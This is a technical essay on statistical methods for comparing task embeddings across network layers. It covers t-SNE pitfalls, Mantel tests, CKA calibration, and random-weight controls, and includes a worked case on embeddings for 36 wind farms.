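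Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a new kind of agent on the same benchmarks. In *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, they plotted 80 embeddings, each with 96 numbers and a length of 1, again with t-SNE. The two benchmarks formed separate groups, and tasks with similar movements or bodies tended to be close together. They conclude that the embedding reflects meaningful similarities between tasks. One DMControl task, "Hopper Hop", in which a one-legged robot hops, was isolated from the main group, and the agent did poorly on it. They infer that the task's data distribution differs severely from the others and that this impedes learning. They call this a hypothesis in the plot's caption but treat it as established in the discussion.

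The plot is good evidence that most tasks have their nearest neighbours in their own benchmark. Hansen and colleagues' earlier plot and Nauman and colleagues' PCA plot of 80 control tasks, in which similar bodies clustered, make it more likely that control agents arrange embeddings by body. But the benchmarks differ in the number and meaning of their observations, so the split between them may reflect where a task came from rather than what it requires. The finer groups are harder to judge because almost any arrangement of 50 tasks about pushing, pulling, opening and closing would put some related pairs together, and the paper gives no count of these pairs to compare with chance.

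The claim about Hopper Hop is much weaker. It isn't clear how the agent acquired that embedding. The text describes pretraining on 70 tasks and fine-tuning on 10 unseen ones, but the caption says the agent trained on all 80. Hopper Hop also appears among the fine-tuning results. If it was one of the unseen tasks, its position may depend on how its embedding was initialized. Hansen and colleagues initialize a new task's embedding either as a copy of a similar task's embedding or as a random vector. A random vector of length 1 in 96 dimensions is about √2 ≈ 1.41 from every other task's embedding, so it could look isolated whatever the task's data were like.

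Even if the row was fully trained, an isolated embedding could be a result of poor learning rather than its cause, or both could follow from something else, such as sparse rewards. The plot does not show the data distribution. There is also only one such case, and it is not known how many tasks at the edge of the plot were learned well.

These alternatives can be tested. Ranking Hopper Hop's distance to its nearest neighbours in the original 96 dimensions against the same distances for all 80 tasks would show whether it is isolated at all. Other DMControl tasks with the same body, such as Hopper Stand, are a natural comparison. Comparing the tasks' observations and rewards directly would show whether Hopper Hop's data are unusual, and checking all tasks over several training runs would show whether isolated tasks tend to score low. To test whether isolation causes poor learning, one could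 fine-tune on Hopper Hop twice, initializing its embedding from Hopper Stand's in one run and from a random vector in the other, with everything else equal. If the embedding in the first run stays near those of related tasks but the agent still learns badly, isolation is not the explanation.

### A procedure for task plots

Running the projection several times can reveal unstable structure, but the runs can also agree on structure that isn't in the data. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 data sets. On one, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. On another, a featureless three-dimensional cloud, the median of 1,000 aligned runs was almost identical to a single run, and both contained the same spurious dense and sparse areas. Adding around 1% or 5% noise to the data before each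 run reduced the spurious structure without much harm to the projection's quality. A procedure for plotting task embeddings should therefore vary the data as well as the random seed.

1. Before looking at any plot, write down the groups you expect and give each a colour or symbol. Include dull explanations, such as the source of the data and the number of training examples, and colour a second copy by those.
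2. Make a PCA plot. Label the axes with their shares of the variance, use the same scale on both, and look at the third component too.
3. Make t-SNE plots with at least five seeds at each of several perplexities. For 36 tasks, 3, 5 and 10 are sensible values. Repeat some of them with slight noise added or a few tasks left out, and show all the plots, not only the tidiest.
4. Generate random tables with as many rows and columns as the real one, and scale their rows to the same lengths. Project them with identical settings and colours. If a colleague who hasn't seen the results can't pick out the real plot from among 19 random ones, it is not evidence of structure. A guess would succeed one time in 20.
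5. Turn whatever still stands out into a statement about distances, for example that two DMControl tasks with the same body are closer on average than two with different bodies. Test it on the distance matrix of the original vectors. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis, such as clustering, on the coordinates of the plot, because it would pick up the projection's distortions.

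## Comparing distance matrices between layers

A task's vector may have 12 numbers in the embedding table and 140 at the next layer, so researchers can't subtract one from the other to see what changed. They can instead compare the distances between tasks at each layer. A distance matrix has one row and one column per task, however wide the layer is, so the matrices of any two layers can be compared entry by entry.

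1. At each layer, compute the distance between every pair of layer task vectors and enter it in an M × M matrix, where M is the number of tasks.
2. Keep the entries above the diagonal. The diagonal contains only zeros, and the entries below it repeat those above. This leaves M(M − 1)/2 distances, which is 6 for four tasks and 630 for 36.
3. List the distances of both layers in the same order of pairs and correlate the two lists. The result is the matrix correlation.
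4. Shuffle the task labels of one matrix many times, repeating step 3 each time. These scores form the permutation null, which shows what unrelated arrangements would give.

If a_ij and b_ij are the distances between tasks i and j at the two layers, and ā and b̄ are the averages over all pairs, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ_(i<j) ( a_ij − ā )( b_ij − b̄ ) / √( Σ_(i<j) ( a_ij − ā )² · Σ_(i<j) ( b_ij − b̄ )² )

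The matrix correlation r equals 1 whenever the distances at one layer are a rising straight-line function of those at the other. If a layer doubles every distance, r stays at 1. It also stays at 1 for the four tasks in the t-SNE example, whose distances went from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, although their clusters had almost vanished. Because r can't show that tasks have moved closer together or that their differences have faded, it makes sense to also report the average and spread of the distances.

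### Three distances and what they ignore

The Euclidean distance between vectors u and v is the length of their difference, |u − v|. It doesn't change if one adds the same vector to every task's vector or rotates all the vectors together.

Cosine distance is 1 − u·v / ( |u| |v| ). Changing the length of a task's vector leaves all its distances unchanged, but moving the origin can change them, which is why centring could turn a cosine similarity of 0.98 into −1 in the earlier three-task example.

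Correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation between the entries of u and v. This equals the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths or change when a constant is added to all of a task's units. Unlike the other two distances, it can change when all the vectors rotate together, because subtracting the mean removes each vector's component along the direction in which all units rise equally, and a rotation can change that component. Correlation distance is useless for vectors with very few entries. With two units, every vector becomes a multiple of (1, −1) after the subtraction, so all distances are 0 or 2.

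Euclidean distance is a sensible default for task embeddings that enter a network by addition or concatenation, because doubling the length of the transformed embedding doubles how far it shifts the layer. If all vectors have length 1, as in Cheng and colleagues' table of 80 control tasks, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance hardly matters. The squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance, so both rank the pairs in the same order.

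### A layer that stretches one axis

For example, four tasks could lie at the corners of a rectangle: A(0, 0), B(1, 0), C(0, 3) and D(1, 3). If a layer multiplies the first coordinate by six and leaves the second unchanged, B moves to (6, 0) and D moves to (6, 3).

| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 6 |
| A–C | 3 | 3 |
| A–D | 3.16 | 6.71 |
| B–C | 3.16 | 6.71 |
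| B–D | 3 | 3 |
| C–D | 1 | 6 |

The average distance is 2.39 before and 5.24 after. Subtracting these averages gives −1.39, 0.61 and 0.77 for the three different distances before the layer, and 0.76, −2.24 and 1.47 after it. Each occurs twice. The products add up to −2.58, and the squares add up to 5.80 and 15.50, so

r = −2.58 / √( 5.80 × 15.50 ) ≈ −0.27

This number alone doesn't show that the layer destroyed the similarity structure. The layer did change which tasks are close: A's nearest neighbour was B and is now C. But it lost no information, because dividing the first coordinate by six restores the original vectors exactly. The next layer's weights could do this division, and the network's outputs would then be the same as if the stretch had never happened.

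A high matrix correlation doesn't guarantee that a layer preserved the information, either. Suppose the rectangle is only 0.1 wide instead of 1, and a layer sets the first coordinate to zero. The four long distances barely change and the two short ones fall from 0.1 to 0, so r is above 0.999. But A and B are now the same point, as are C and D, so no later layer can distinguish A from B or C from D.

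Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank before correlating. In the stretching example, A–B and C–D go from the shortest distances to the middle ones, A–C and B–D go from the middle to the shortest, and the diagonals stay the longest. The rank correlation is 0.50, so switching from Pearson to Spearman changes the sign. Both correlations are correct, because stretching partly preserved the order of the distances but did not even roughly preserve their proportions.

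*Statistical and computational methods for integrating microbiome, host genomics, and metabolomics data* recommends rank correlations when two sets of distances may not be linearly related.

 

However, *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) finds no obvious reason why other correlation measures should improve the test. For task vectors, whether rank correlation helps depends on the distances. Ranks protect against a single remote task that would dominate the Pearson correlation. Squaring all the distances also leaves the ranks unchanged, while it moves the Pearson value in the example from −0.27 to −0.18. But when all distances are nearly equal, ranks turn tiny and possibly random differences into large ones. Reporting both correlations takes little extra work, and a wide gap between them is a reason to look at the individual pairs.

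### Shuffling the task labels

The 630 distances between 36 tasks are not independent, because moving one task changes its distances to all 35 others. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) gives this dependence as the reason the usual t test for a correlation does not apply.

The large number of pairs can make the evidence that two layers agree look much stronger than it is. Suppose, as an extreme case, that at both layers one task is far away and the other 35 are equally close to each other. If the remote task is the same at both layers, the matrix correlation is 1, and a t test on 630 pairs would give an extremely small p-value. But the layers agree only on which of the 36 tasks is remote, which would happen by chance one time in 36, so the correct p-value is about 0.03.

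The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967, checks whether two distance matrices are more similar than chance would explain. It shuffles the task labels of one matrix, so that rows and columns move together, and recomputes the similarity score. This keeps the distances consistent with an arrangement of points, whereas shuffling entries individually could put A next to B and B next to C, but A far from C. Mantel's original score was the sum of the products a_ij b_ij. It gives the same p-value as the Pearson correlation because shuffling labels doesn't change the average or spread of the distances.

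With K random shufflings, the p-value for a positive relation is

p = ( 1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ observed score ) / ( K + 1 )

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the permutation p-value counts the observed labelling as one of the possible labellings. *Statistical and computational methods for integrating microbiome, host genomics, and metabolomics data* leaves out these ones, which can give a p-value of exactly 0.

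Four tasks have only 24 possible labellings, few enough to check them all. In the stretching example, they produce six different correlations, each four times: 0.99, 0.97, −0.27, −0.40, −0.59 and −0.70. Twelve of the 24 are at least as high as the observed −0.27, so p = 0.5. Each value occurs four times because a rectangle is symmetric. For example, swapping both A with B and C with D leaves every distance unchanged. At least four labellings therefore always match the observed correlation, so p can't fall below 4/24 ≈ 0.17. Even a layer that left every distance unchanged would not give a significant result. Without symmetry, the lowest possible p is 1/24 ≈ 0.04 for four tasks and 1/120 ≈ 0.008 for five.

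Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, proposed a new measure of how hard it is to transfer an image classifier from one task to another. They used the Mantel test to compare it with the difficulty of ordinary fine-tuning. For four tasks, they found r = 0.428 and p = 0.13. They list p = 0.09 for the fine-tuning matrix compared with itself, so no measure could be expected to reach the usual 5% threshold on these tasks. For five other tasks, they found a much lower r of 0.14, with p = 0.05. Four or five tasks are too few to establish the strong correlation described in their abstract.

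### Objections to the Mantel test

Ecologists and geneticists have used the Mantel test for decades, mostly to compare genetic with geographic distances, and have criticised it for nearly as long. One complaint is that it often misses real relationships. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) cites simulations in which it had less power than tests based on inner products or on distance covariance, a statistic that responds to every kind of dependence. *Adaptive Mantel Test for AssociationTesting in Imaging Genetics Data* (2017) describes the classical version's power as extremely low even with a modest number of features.

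Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, reply that the Mantel test's power depends on the hypothesis. When they gave two properties of 25 objects a correlation of 0.5 and converted each property into distances, the correlation between the distance matrices averaged only 0.14, and the test detected the relationship in 47% of simulations. When they imposed the correlation of 0.5 on the distances themselves, the test detected it in 92% of simulations with only ten objects. They conclude that the test does not lack power if the question is about distances.

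The reply is somewhat persuasive here because whether related tasks stay close is a question about distances. But Quilodrán and colleagues imposed the correlation on every pair, which gave them 45 correlated values for ten objects. Distances between task vectors are much more constrained because they all come from one set of points, so the statistical power for tasks probably lies between the two cases.

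In the simulations, negative relationships also became positive when the data were converted to distances. If x rises by 1 between two objects and y falls by 1, both distances are 1. Losing the sign is a defect when the sign matters, as it often does in ecology, but it helps when comparing layers, because a layer that only reverses every vector leaves the distances between tasks unchanged.

False positives are a more serious concern. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated variables at 50 places on a map, with each variable changing smoothly so that neighbouring places had similar values. For the smoothest variables they tried, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives in 25% to 40% of cases, and in up to 55% with 200 places. With real elevations from 196 sites in Cameroon and a simulated infection rate, the false positive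 rate was 27.5%. The partial Mantel test, which is supposed to control for a third matrix such as geographic distance, did not solve the problem.

*Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* explains that shuffling destroys the smoothness of a map. Two smooth maps resemble each other by accident more often than a smooth map resembles a scrambled one, so the null distribution is too narrow and the error rate is inflated. Quilodrán and colleagues confirmed the inflation but found that it arises only if both variables are smooth. If just one is, the error rate stays at or below 5%. Both may be smooth when researchers compare task embeddings with an outside property. For wind parks, the embeddings and the age of the turbines may each vary by region, and the two distance matrices could then correlate without any direct link between them.

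The null hypothesis is rarely plausible when the matrices come from two layers of the same network. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* describes the test as suited to matrices from two independent data sets, but successive layers are not independent, because the network computes one from the other. A small p-value rejects only the hypothesis that the two arrangements are unrelated. Even a linear layer with random weights will often produce a small p-value, so a claim that training preserved the similarities also needs an untrained control.

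### Centred kernel alignment and shared neighbours

Instead of distances, one can compare inner products. Let X and Y be matrices with one row per task that hold the layer task vectors of two layers, after subtracting the average task vector from every row. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖ XᵀY ‖² / ( ‖ XᵀX ‖ · ‖ YᵀY ‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to compute the inner product of every two tasks at each layer, multiply the matching entries of the two resulting M × M matrices, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two matrices. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's vectors or multiplying them all by one number does not change it, but stretching one axis does.

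In the four-task example, the centred coordinates are (±0.5, ±1.5) before the layer and (±3, ±1.5) after it. XᵀX has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 36 and 9, XᵀY has 6 and 9, and all other entries are zero. So

CKA = ( 36 + 81 ) / ( √82 × √1377 ) ≈ 0.35

The CKA between the two layers is below 0.45, the average over the 24 labellings. The layers therefore agree less than they typically would under a random relabelling, although the value might look like moderate agreement on its own. The average is this high because CKA includes each task's inner product with itself. These products are never negative, and shuffling the labels still pairs them with each other.

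Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores sizes altogether. For each task i, find its k nearest tasks at both layers, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and average the share that they have in common:

overlap = (1/M) Σ_i | N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i) | / k

For the four tasks, the overlap is 0 with k = 1, because every task changes its nearest neighbour. With k = 2 it is 1, because each task's diagonal partner is the farthest task both before and after. The choice of k can therefore decide the result when there are few tasks, so it is best to fix k in advance or show results for several values.

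### Scores that unrelated vectors get

CKA's floor depends on layer width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this effect in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to test that hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge, even between image models and text models. Much of the evidence for it consists of similarity scores that rise with model size, but larger models also have wider layers.

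Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent random vectors with d₁ and d₂ dimensions and n samples, the expected squared size of the cross-covariance, which is XᵀY / (n − 1), is d₁d₂ / (n − 1). It is not zero, and it grows with both widths. For normally distributed entries, dividing by the expected sizes of XᵀX and YᵀY gives a simple approximation:

expected CKA ≈ √( d₁d₂ / ( (n + d₁)(n + d₂) ) )

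When researchers compare tasks, n is the number of tasks. Running more inputs through the network makes each layer task vector more precise but does not add to n. For 36 tasks with random vectors of 12 and 140 dimensions,

√( 12 × 140 / ( 48 × 176 ) ) = √( 1,680 / 8,448 ) ≈ 0.45

This value equals the four-task average only by coincidence. With 1,024 samples, as Gröger and colleagues used for their image and text models, unrelated vectors of the same widths would have a CKA of only 0.04. With 36 tasks and two layers of 140 units each, they would have a CKA of about 0.80. A rise in CKA from a narrow pair of layers to a wide one may therefore be due to width alone.

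Gröger and colleagues also prove that when two representations do share a signal, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the sample size stays fixed, however weak the signal is.

The neighbour overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on width. Each task has five nearest neighbours among 35 others, and if the two layers are unrelated, each of the five has a 5/35 chance of also being a neighbour at the other layer. The expected overlap is therefore k / (M − 1) = 5/35 ≈ 0.14, whether the vectors have 12 dimensions or 140. The average matrix correlation over all relabellings is exactly zero, because the relabellings assign each distance to every pair equally often. The six values in the four-task example add up to zero. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the Spearman version also stayed near zero as width increased. With few tasks, however, the scores for unrelated arrangements can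 vary widely around zero, so a high value is not necessarily meaningful.

Searching for the best match inflates scores as well. Researchers who compare two networks often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs. If unrelated layers scored 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 144 independent scores would typically be about 0.26. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. In simulations of pure noise, the highest CKA was clearly greater for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

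### Calibrating a score by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling labels in the same way as the Mantel test, and their correction can be applied to any similarity score. The procedure for one pair of layers is as follows.

1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and recompute the score, at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the observed one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shufflings, this is the 191st of 201.
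4. Report max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ), along with the p-value.

For example, if 36 tasks have a CKA of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A score of 1 stays at 1, and any score up to the threshold becomes 0. If the reported score is the highest over many layer pairs, each shuffle must use the same new order of labels at all layers of the second network, and the null distribution consists of the highest score from each shuffle. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still leaves some inflation. The calculation is fast because shuffling only reorders distances or inner products that have already been computed.

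Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For a version of CKA that leaves out self-comparisons, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours, it only fell from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both the global measures, such as CKA, and the neighbour measures, so the models share some structure. But most of the evidence that larger models share more of it disappeared on the global measures. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, not on how far apart the items are.

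The method assumes that the task labels are interchangeable if the layers are unrelated. Tasks that come in groups violate this assumption, so Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling labels only within groups. For example, the 80 control tasks from the earlier plots come from two benchmarks. Two layers that only separate the benchmarks would easily score above a null that mixes all 80 labels. Shuffling within each benchmark preserves that separation in every shuffled matrix, so the observed score exceeds the null only if the layers also share finer similarities among tasks.

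You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the conclusion about local neighbours. Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in being local, but it also differs in asking only which items are related and not how far apart they are. To separate the two, You and colleagues introduced a global measure that ignores distances too. It connects all n items by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, at each layer, and counts the links that the two trees share:

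tree overlap = number of shared links / (n − 1)

After the same calibration, this score also rose with model capability. So the agreement seems to extend beyond close neighbours if we compare only which items are linked.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as its two lengths diverge. The weight is exp( −| log L_X − log L_Y | / τ ), where L_X and L_Y are the link's lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its own representation, and τ here sets the tolerance. Agreement weakened and the trend flattened as they lowered τ from 1 to 0.01 and 0.0001. The lower settings are very strict, since a link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 but less than a hundredth of a percent at τ = 0.01. Independently trained networks could hardly be expected to agree that precisely, so the result is better evidence that distances don't match closely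 than that they don't match at all.

In the four-task example, the two trees share two of their three links. Chance would often produce the same overlap, because trees with randomly relabelled tasks share half their links on average, or 1.5 of the three. For 36 tasks, the average share expected by chance is 2/36 ≈ 0.06.

### Which measure for which question

The measures disagree about the stretching layer because they capture different properties of it. The last column gives the average score for unrelated random vectors for 36 tasks, with 12 dimensions at one layer and 140 at the other.

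| Question | Measure | Stretching example | Unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the distances keep their relative sizes? | Pearson matrix correlation | −0.27 | 0 |
| Do the pairs keep their order from nearest to farthest? | Spearman matrix correlation | 0.50 | 0 |
| Do the tasks still vary mainly along the same lines? | Linear CKA | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Does each task keep its closest tasks? | Neighbour overlap | 0 (k = 1), 1 (k = 2) | 0.14 (k = 5) |
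| Do the same links connect the whole set? | Tree overlap | 0.67 | 0.06 |

Neighbour overlap most directly tests the claim that related tasks stay together through the layers, because that claim is mostly about close tasks. Spearman correlation between the distance matrices is a useful addition because it also reflects whether whole groups have changed places. CKA is the hardest of the three to interpret with a few dozen tasks, and it needs calibration before it is used to compare layers of different widths.

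The scores in the table don't measure whether a layer has lost information about the tasks. For a linear layer, we can check this directly from the weight matrix B. Two tasks remain distinct unless B maps the difference between their embeddings to zero, no matter how low the matrix correlation is.

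## A worked case: forecasting power for 36 wind farms

Schreiber and colleagues made much of this comparison on their wind-power network. In a supplement to their paper, they trace the farms' embeddings from the embedding table through the first learned linear map, using t-SNE plots, a correlation between distances, and heatmaps of single channels. This step is simple enough that one can calculate what each check would show if the map's weights were random.

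### The network and its data

Each task is to forecast one wind farm's output 24 to 48 hours ahead. The input is a weather forecast with seven features, such as wind speed and direction, at 96 quarter-hour steps. The data cover 45 farms across Europe over two years. Schreiber and colleagues trained on the first year, about 28,400 samples per farm, and tested on the rest.

The network is a stack of residual blocks. Within a block, the data pass twice through a convolution that combines each time step with earlier ones, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The block then adds its own input to the result, after another convolution if the numbers of channels differ. Finally, it adds the farm's transformed embedding:

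h′(τ) = F(x)(τ) + P x(τ) + B w_m + b

Here τ is the time step, F stands for the two convolutions with their ReLUs, and P adjusts the number of channels. The term B w_m + b comes from a convolution with a kernel size of one. Such a convolution computes each output from a single time step, so it can only multiply the channels at that step by a matrix B and add a bias b. The bias cancels when we subtract one farm's term from another's.

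The supplement analyses 36 tasks without naming the data set, but the numbers fit only the wind data. Schreiber and colleagues divided the farms into five groups and trained on four at a time, so each farm was held out once. With 45 wind farms, that leaves 36 for training. The first block has 140 channels, which is the seven weather features times 20, the largest widening factor they tried. The solar data, with 21 farms and 38 features, fit neither the 36 tasks nor the 140 channels.

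### Three checks and their conclusions

The embedding table had 36 rows of 12 numbers, and the transformed embeddings formed a 36 × 140 matrix. Schreiber and colleagues first plotted both with t-SNE. Farms 29, 12, 30, 10 and 34 were close together in both plots, even over several runs, and so were farms 26, 5, 13, 32 and 33. Farm 11 was near farm 29's group in the first plot but closest to farms 22, 23, 24, 20 and 16 in the second. The researchers suggest that farm 11 may be less similar to the others.

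t-SNE plots can't be compared directly, so they also computed the Euclidean distances between farms in both matrices. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances was above 0.9. They conclude that the map does not drastically change the similarities in the embedding table.

The third check was a series of heatmaps, each showing the distances between all farms in a single channel. The heatmaps differed strongly: in channel 2, farm 30 was far from every other farm, while in channel 3 it was not, but farms 20 and 21 were far apart. The heatmaps for channels 9, 10 and 11 looked somewhat like checkerboards. Schreiber and colleagues infer that the extra map helps the network learn complex similarities, and they expect particular channels to be responsible for different kinds of weather and terrain.

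The correlation supports their conclusion about the distances. The t-SNE plots add little evidence, because a correlation this high already makes it likely that close farms stay close. The supplement also doesn't report the perplexity, which matters a lot with only 36 farms.

Farm 11 may have moved because it was about equally far from both groups, so a small change in distances was enough to switch its nearest neighbours. That would fit the suggestion that no other farm closely resembles it, but t-SNE might also place such a farm near either group by chance. Its distances to the other 35 farms in the original 12 dimensions would show which explanation is right.

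None of the three checks compares the embeddings with anything known about the farms. The data set contains no information on turbines or terrain, so nobody can tell from it whether farms 29, 12, 30, 10 and 34 have anything in common.

### What a random map would give

A random map would usually produce a correlation above 0.9 too, so training need not explain it. Let v = w_p − w_q, a vector with d entries, be the difference between two farms' embeddings, and let B be a random D × d matrix whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/D.

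1. Each channel multiplies v by one row of B. The result is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance |v|²/D.
2. The squared distance after the map is the sum of D such results squared. It therefore equals |v|² (1 + ε), where the random error ε has mean 0 and variance 2/D. For 140 channels, the standard deviation of ε is √(2/140) ≈ 0.12, so the map typically changes a squared distance by about 12% and a distance by about 6%.
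3. If the embeddings are random too, with independent normal entries, the squared distances |v|² vary from pair to pair. Their variance, divided by their squared mean, is 2/d. For 12 dimensions, the standard deviation is √(2/12) ≈ 41% of the mean.
4. The squared distances after the map contain both kinds of variation, so their relative variance is about 2/d + 2/D. They share only the 2/d with the distances before the map.

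The correlation is the shared variance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

r ≈ (2/d) / √( (2/d) (2/d + 2/D) ) = 1 / √( 1 + d/D )

With d = 12 and D = 140, this gives 1/√1.086 ≈ 0.96. The calculation uses squared distances, but plain distances give nearly the same value because the square root is nearly linear over this range. Values for individual random maps would scatter somewhat around 0.96.

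The formula also implies that a correlation of 0.9 would be surprising only in a narrow layer. With 12 channels, a random map would give a correlation of about 0.71. With about 51 channels it would give 0.9, so in any wider layer random weights should give at least 0.9.

Trained embeddings are not random, and their structure will usually push the correlation higher. If the standard deviation of the squared distances is a fraction s of their mean, the same argument gives

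r ≈ s / √( s² + 2/D )

Distinct groups of farms make some distances much larger than others, which raises s and therefore r. With a random map to 140 channels, r would fall below 0.9 only if s were less than about 0.25. Random embeddings have an s of 0.41, so the distances would have to be unusually similar for that to happen.

The reported correlation of "above 0.9" shows that the first map preserved the similarity structure, but not that training contributed to this. The exact value would help, because 0.99 could mean that the trained map preserved distances better than random maps do, while 0.91 would probably mean that it preserved them less well. The lower value would suggest that training stretched some directions of the embedding more than others.

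Including the zeros on the diagonal of the distance matrices would inflate the correlation, for example from 0.85 to about 0.91 for 36 random embeddings.

### Choosing a control that can fail

The permutation null, which shuffles the farm labels of one matrix, would not reveal this. For 36 random embeddings, the shuffled correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1. A correlation of 0.9 would therefore exceed all 999 shuffled correlations and give the lowest possible p-value, 0.001, as would the correlation of 0.96 from a random map. Shuffling breaks the connection between each farm's embedding and its transformed embedding, and that connection exists even if the map is untrained.

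An untrained control keeps that connection and removes the training instead:

1. Keep the trained embedding table.
2. Replace B with a random matrix of the same size, drawn in the way the network's weights were initialized.
3. Multiply every embedding by the random matrix and compute the matrix correlation.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see where the trained network's correlation falls among the results.

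| Comparison | What is random | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation null | The matching of farms between the two matrices | 0 |
| Random map | The 140 × 12 weights | 0.96, or higher if the farms form groups |
| Whole network untrained | The weights and the embeddings | 0.96 |

The second row is the most useful because it isolates what the trained map contributes. The third row shows that even a network that has learned nothing about wind farms would pass the original check.

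Image networks have the same problem. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, two networks with heavy random noise in their weights had a CKA of 0.99 at the first layer, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version had only 0.95. A random B passes on the similarities in the embedding table, just as these random layers passed on the similarities among the images. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that representational similarity analysis can also give random networks higher scores than networks trained for the same task.

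The result can also depend on how the random networks are made. In another experiment, *Deconfounded Representation Similarity* compared 50 networks trained on small images with one trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. It counted how many of these 50 pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. With ordinary CKA at the third block, all 50 were when the random networks had shuffled weights, but none were when the random networks had large random noise added to their weights. For the wind network, it would make sense to try both freshly drawn weights and a shuffled version of the trained B, which keeps any unusually large weights.

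### Why the channel heatmaps differ

Row c of B, written b_c, determines what channel c receives. The distance between farms p and q in that channel is

d_c(p, q) = | b_c · (w_p − w_q) |

This is the distance between the two farms' embeddings along the direction of b_c, multiplied by the length of b_c. Each heatmap therefore shows the same 12-dimensional embeddings along a single direction.

Different channels can make different pairs of farms look identical, even though none of the channels has learned a new kind of similarity. Suppose three farms have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A channel with the weights (1, 0) gives them the values 0, 1 and 0, so the first and third farms look identical. With the weights (0, 1), the first and second look identical, and with (1, 1), the second and third do.

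For random embeddings in 12 dimensions, the squared distances in one channel have a correlation of 1/√12 ≈ 0.29 with the full squared distances. The average correlation between two channels with random weights is only 1/12 ≈ 0.08. A random map therefore normally produces very different heatmaps for different channels, even though the 140 channels together reproduce the distances almost perfectly. The full squared distance is the sum of the squared distances in all channels, and the differences between channels largely average out in that sum.

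The individual patterns have simple explanations too. Some farm must lie at the end of any line, and if there is a gap before the next one, it will look far from all the others, as farm 30 did in channel 2. Some pair must also be the farthest apart, as farms 20 and 21 may have been in channel 3. If the farms fall into two clumps on the line, each farm is close to those in its own clump and far from those in the other. Because the farm numbers are arbitrary, the clumps are mixed along the axes of the heatmap, which produces something like a checkerboard.

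The heatmaps therefore do not support the conclusion that the similarities need a high-dimensional space. The 140 numbers for a farm are all weighted sums of the same 12 numbers, so the transformed embeddings span at most 12 dimensions. The map may still be useful because it lets the network adjust how strongly each part of the embedding affects each channel. Some channels may well matter mainly in certain weather, but the heatmaps contain no weather data and can't show this. A first test would be to make the same heatmaps for 140 random directions through the trained embeddings. If the trained channels separated the farms into much clearer groups than the random ones did, training would be a plausible reason for the difference.

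### Nothing measured after a nonlinearity

Schreiber and colleagues compared the farms only up to the transformed embedding. After the ReLUs of the next block, the representations of two farms might be close on calm days and far apart in a storm. The correlation of 0.9 does not describe these later layers, where the network computes the forecasts.

A high correlation there would not necessarily be a product of training either. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that layers with random weights and ReLUs approximately preserve the structure of the distances in their input if the data have few underlying dimensions. By their approximation, vectors 90 degrees apart come out about 72 degrees apart, and vectors 30 degrees apart come out about 28 degrees apart. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections,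 Random Fourier Features* (2021), a survey of random projections, presents the result as a theorem for both distances and angles.

A direct calculation shows that distances shrink most between vectors at a large angle, although Giryes and colleagues state the opposite. For vectors of length 1 and a very wide layer whose weights alone would preserve distances, the ReLU reduces the distance between vectors at 30 degrees to 67% of its original value, and the distance between vectors at 90 degrees to 58%. Larger angles still lead to larger distances, so if all embeddings have the same length, such a layer keeps the pairs in the same order from nearest to farthest. The Spearman correlation between distances before and after the layer would then be close to 1 without any training.

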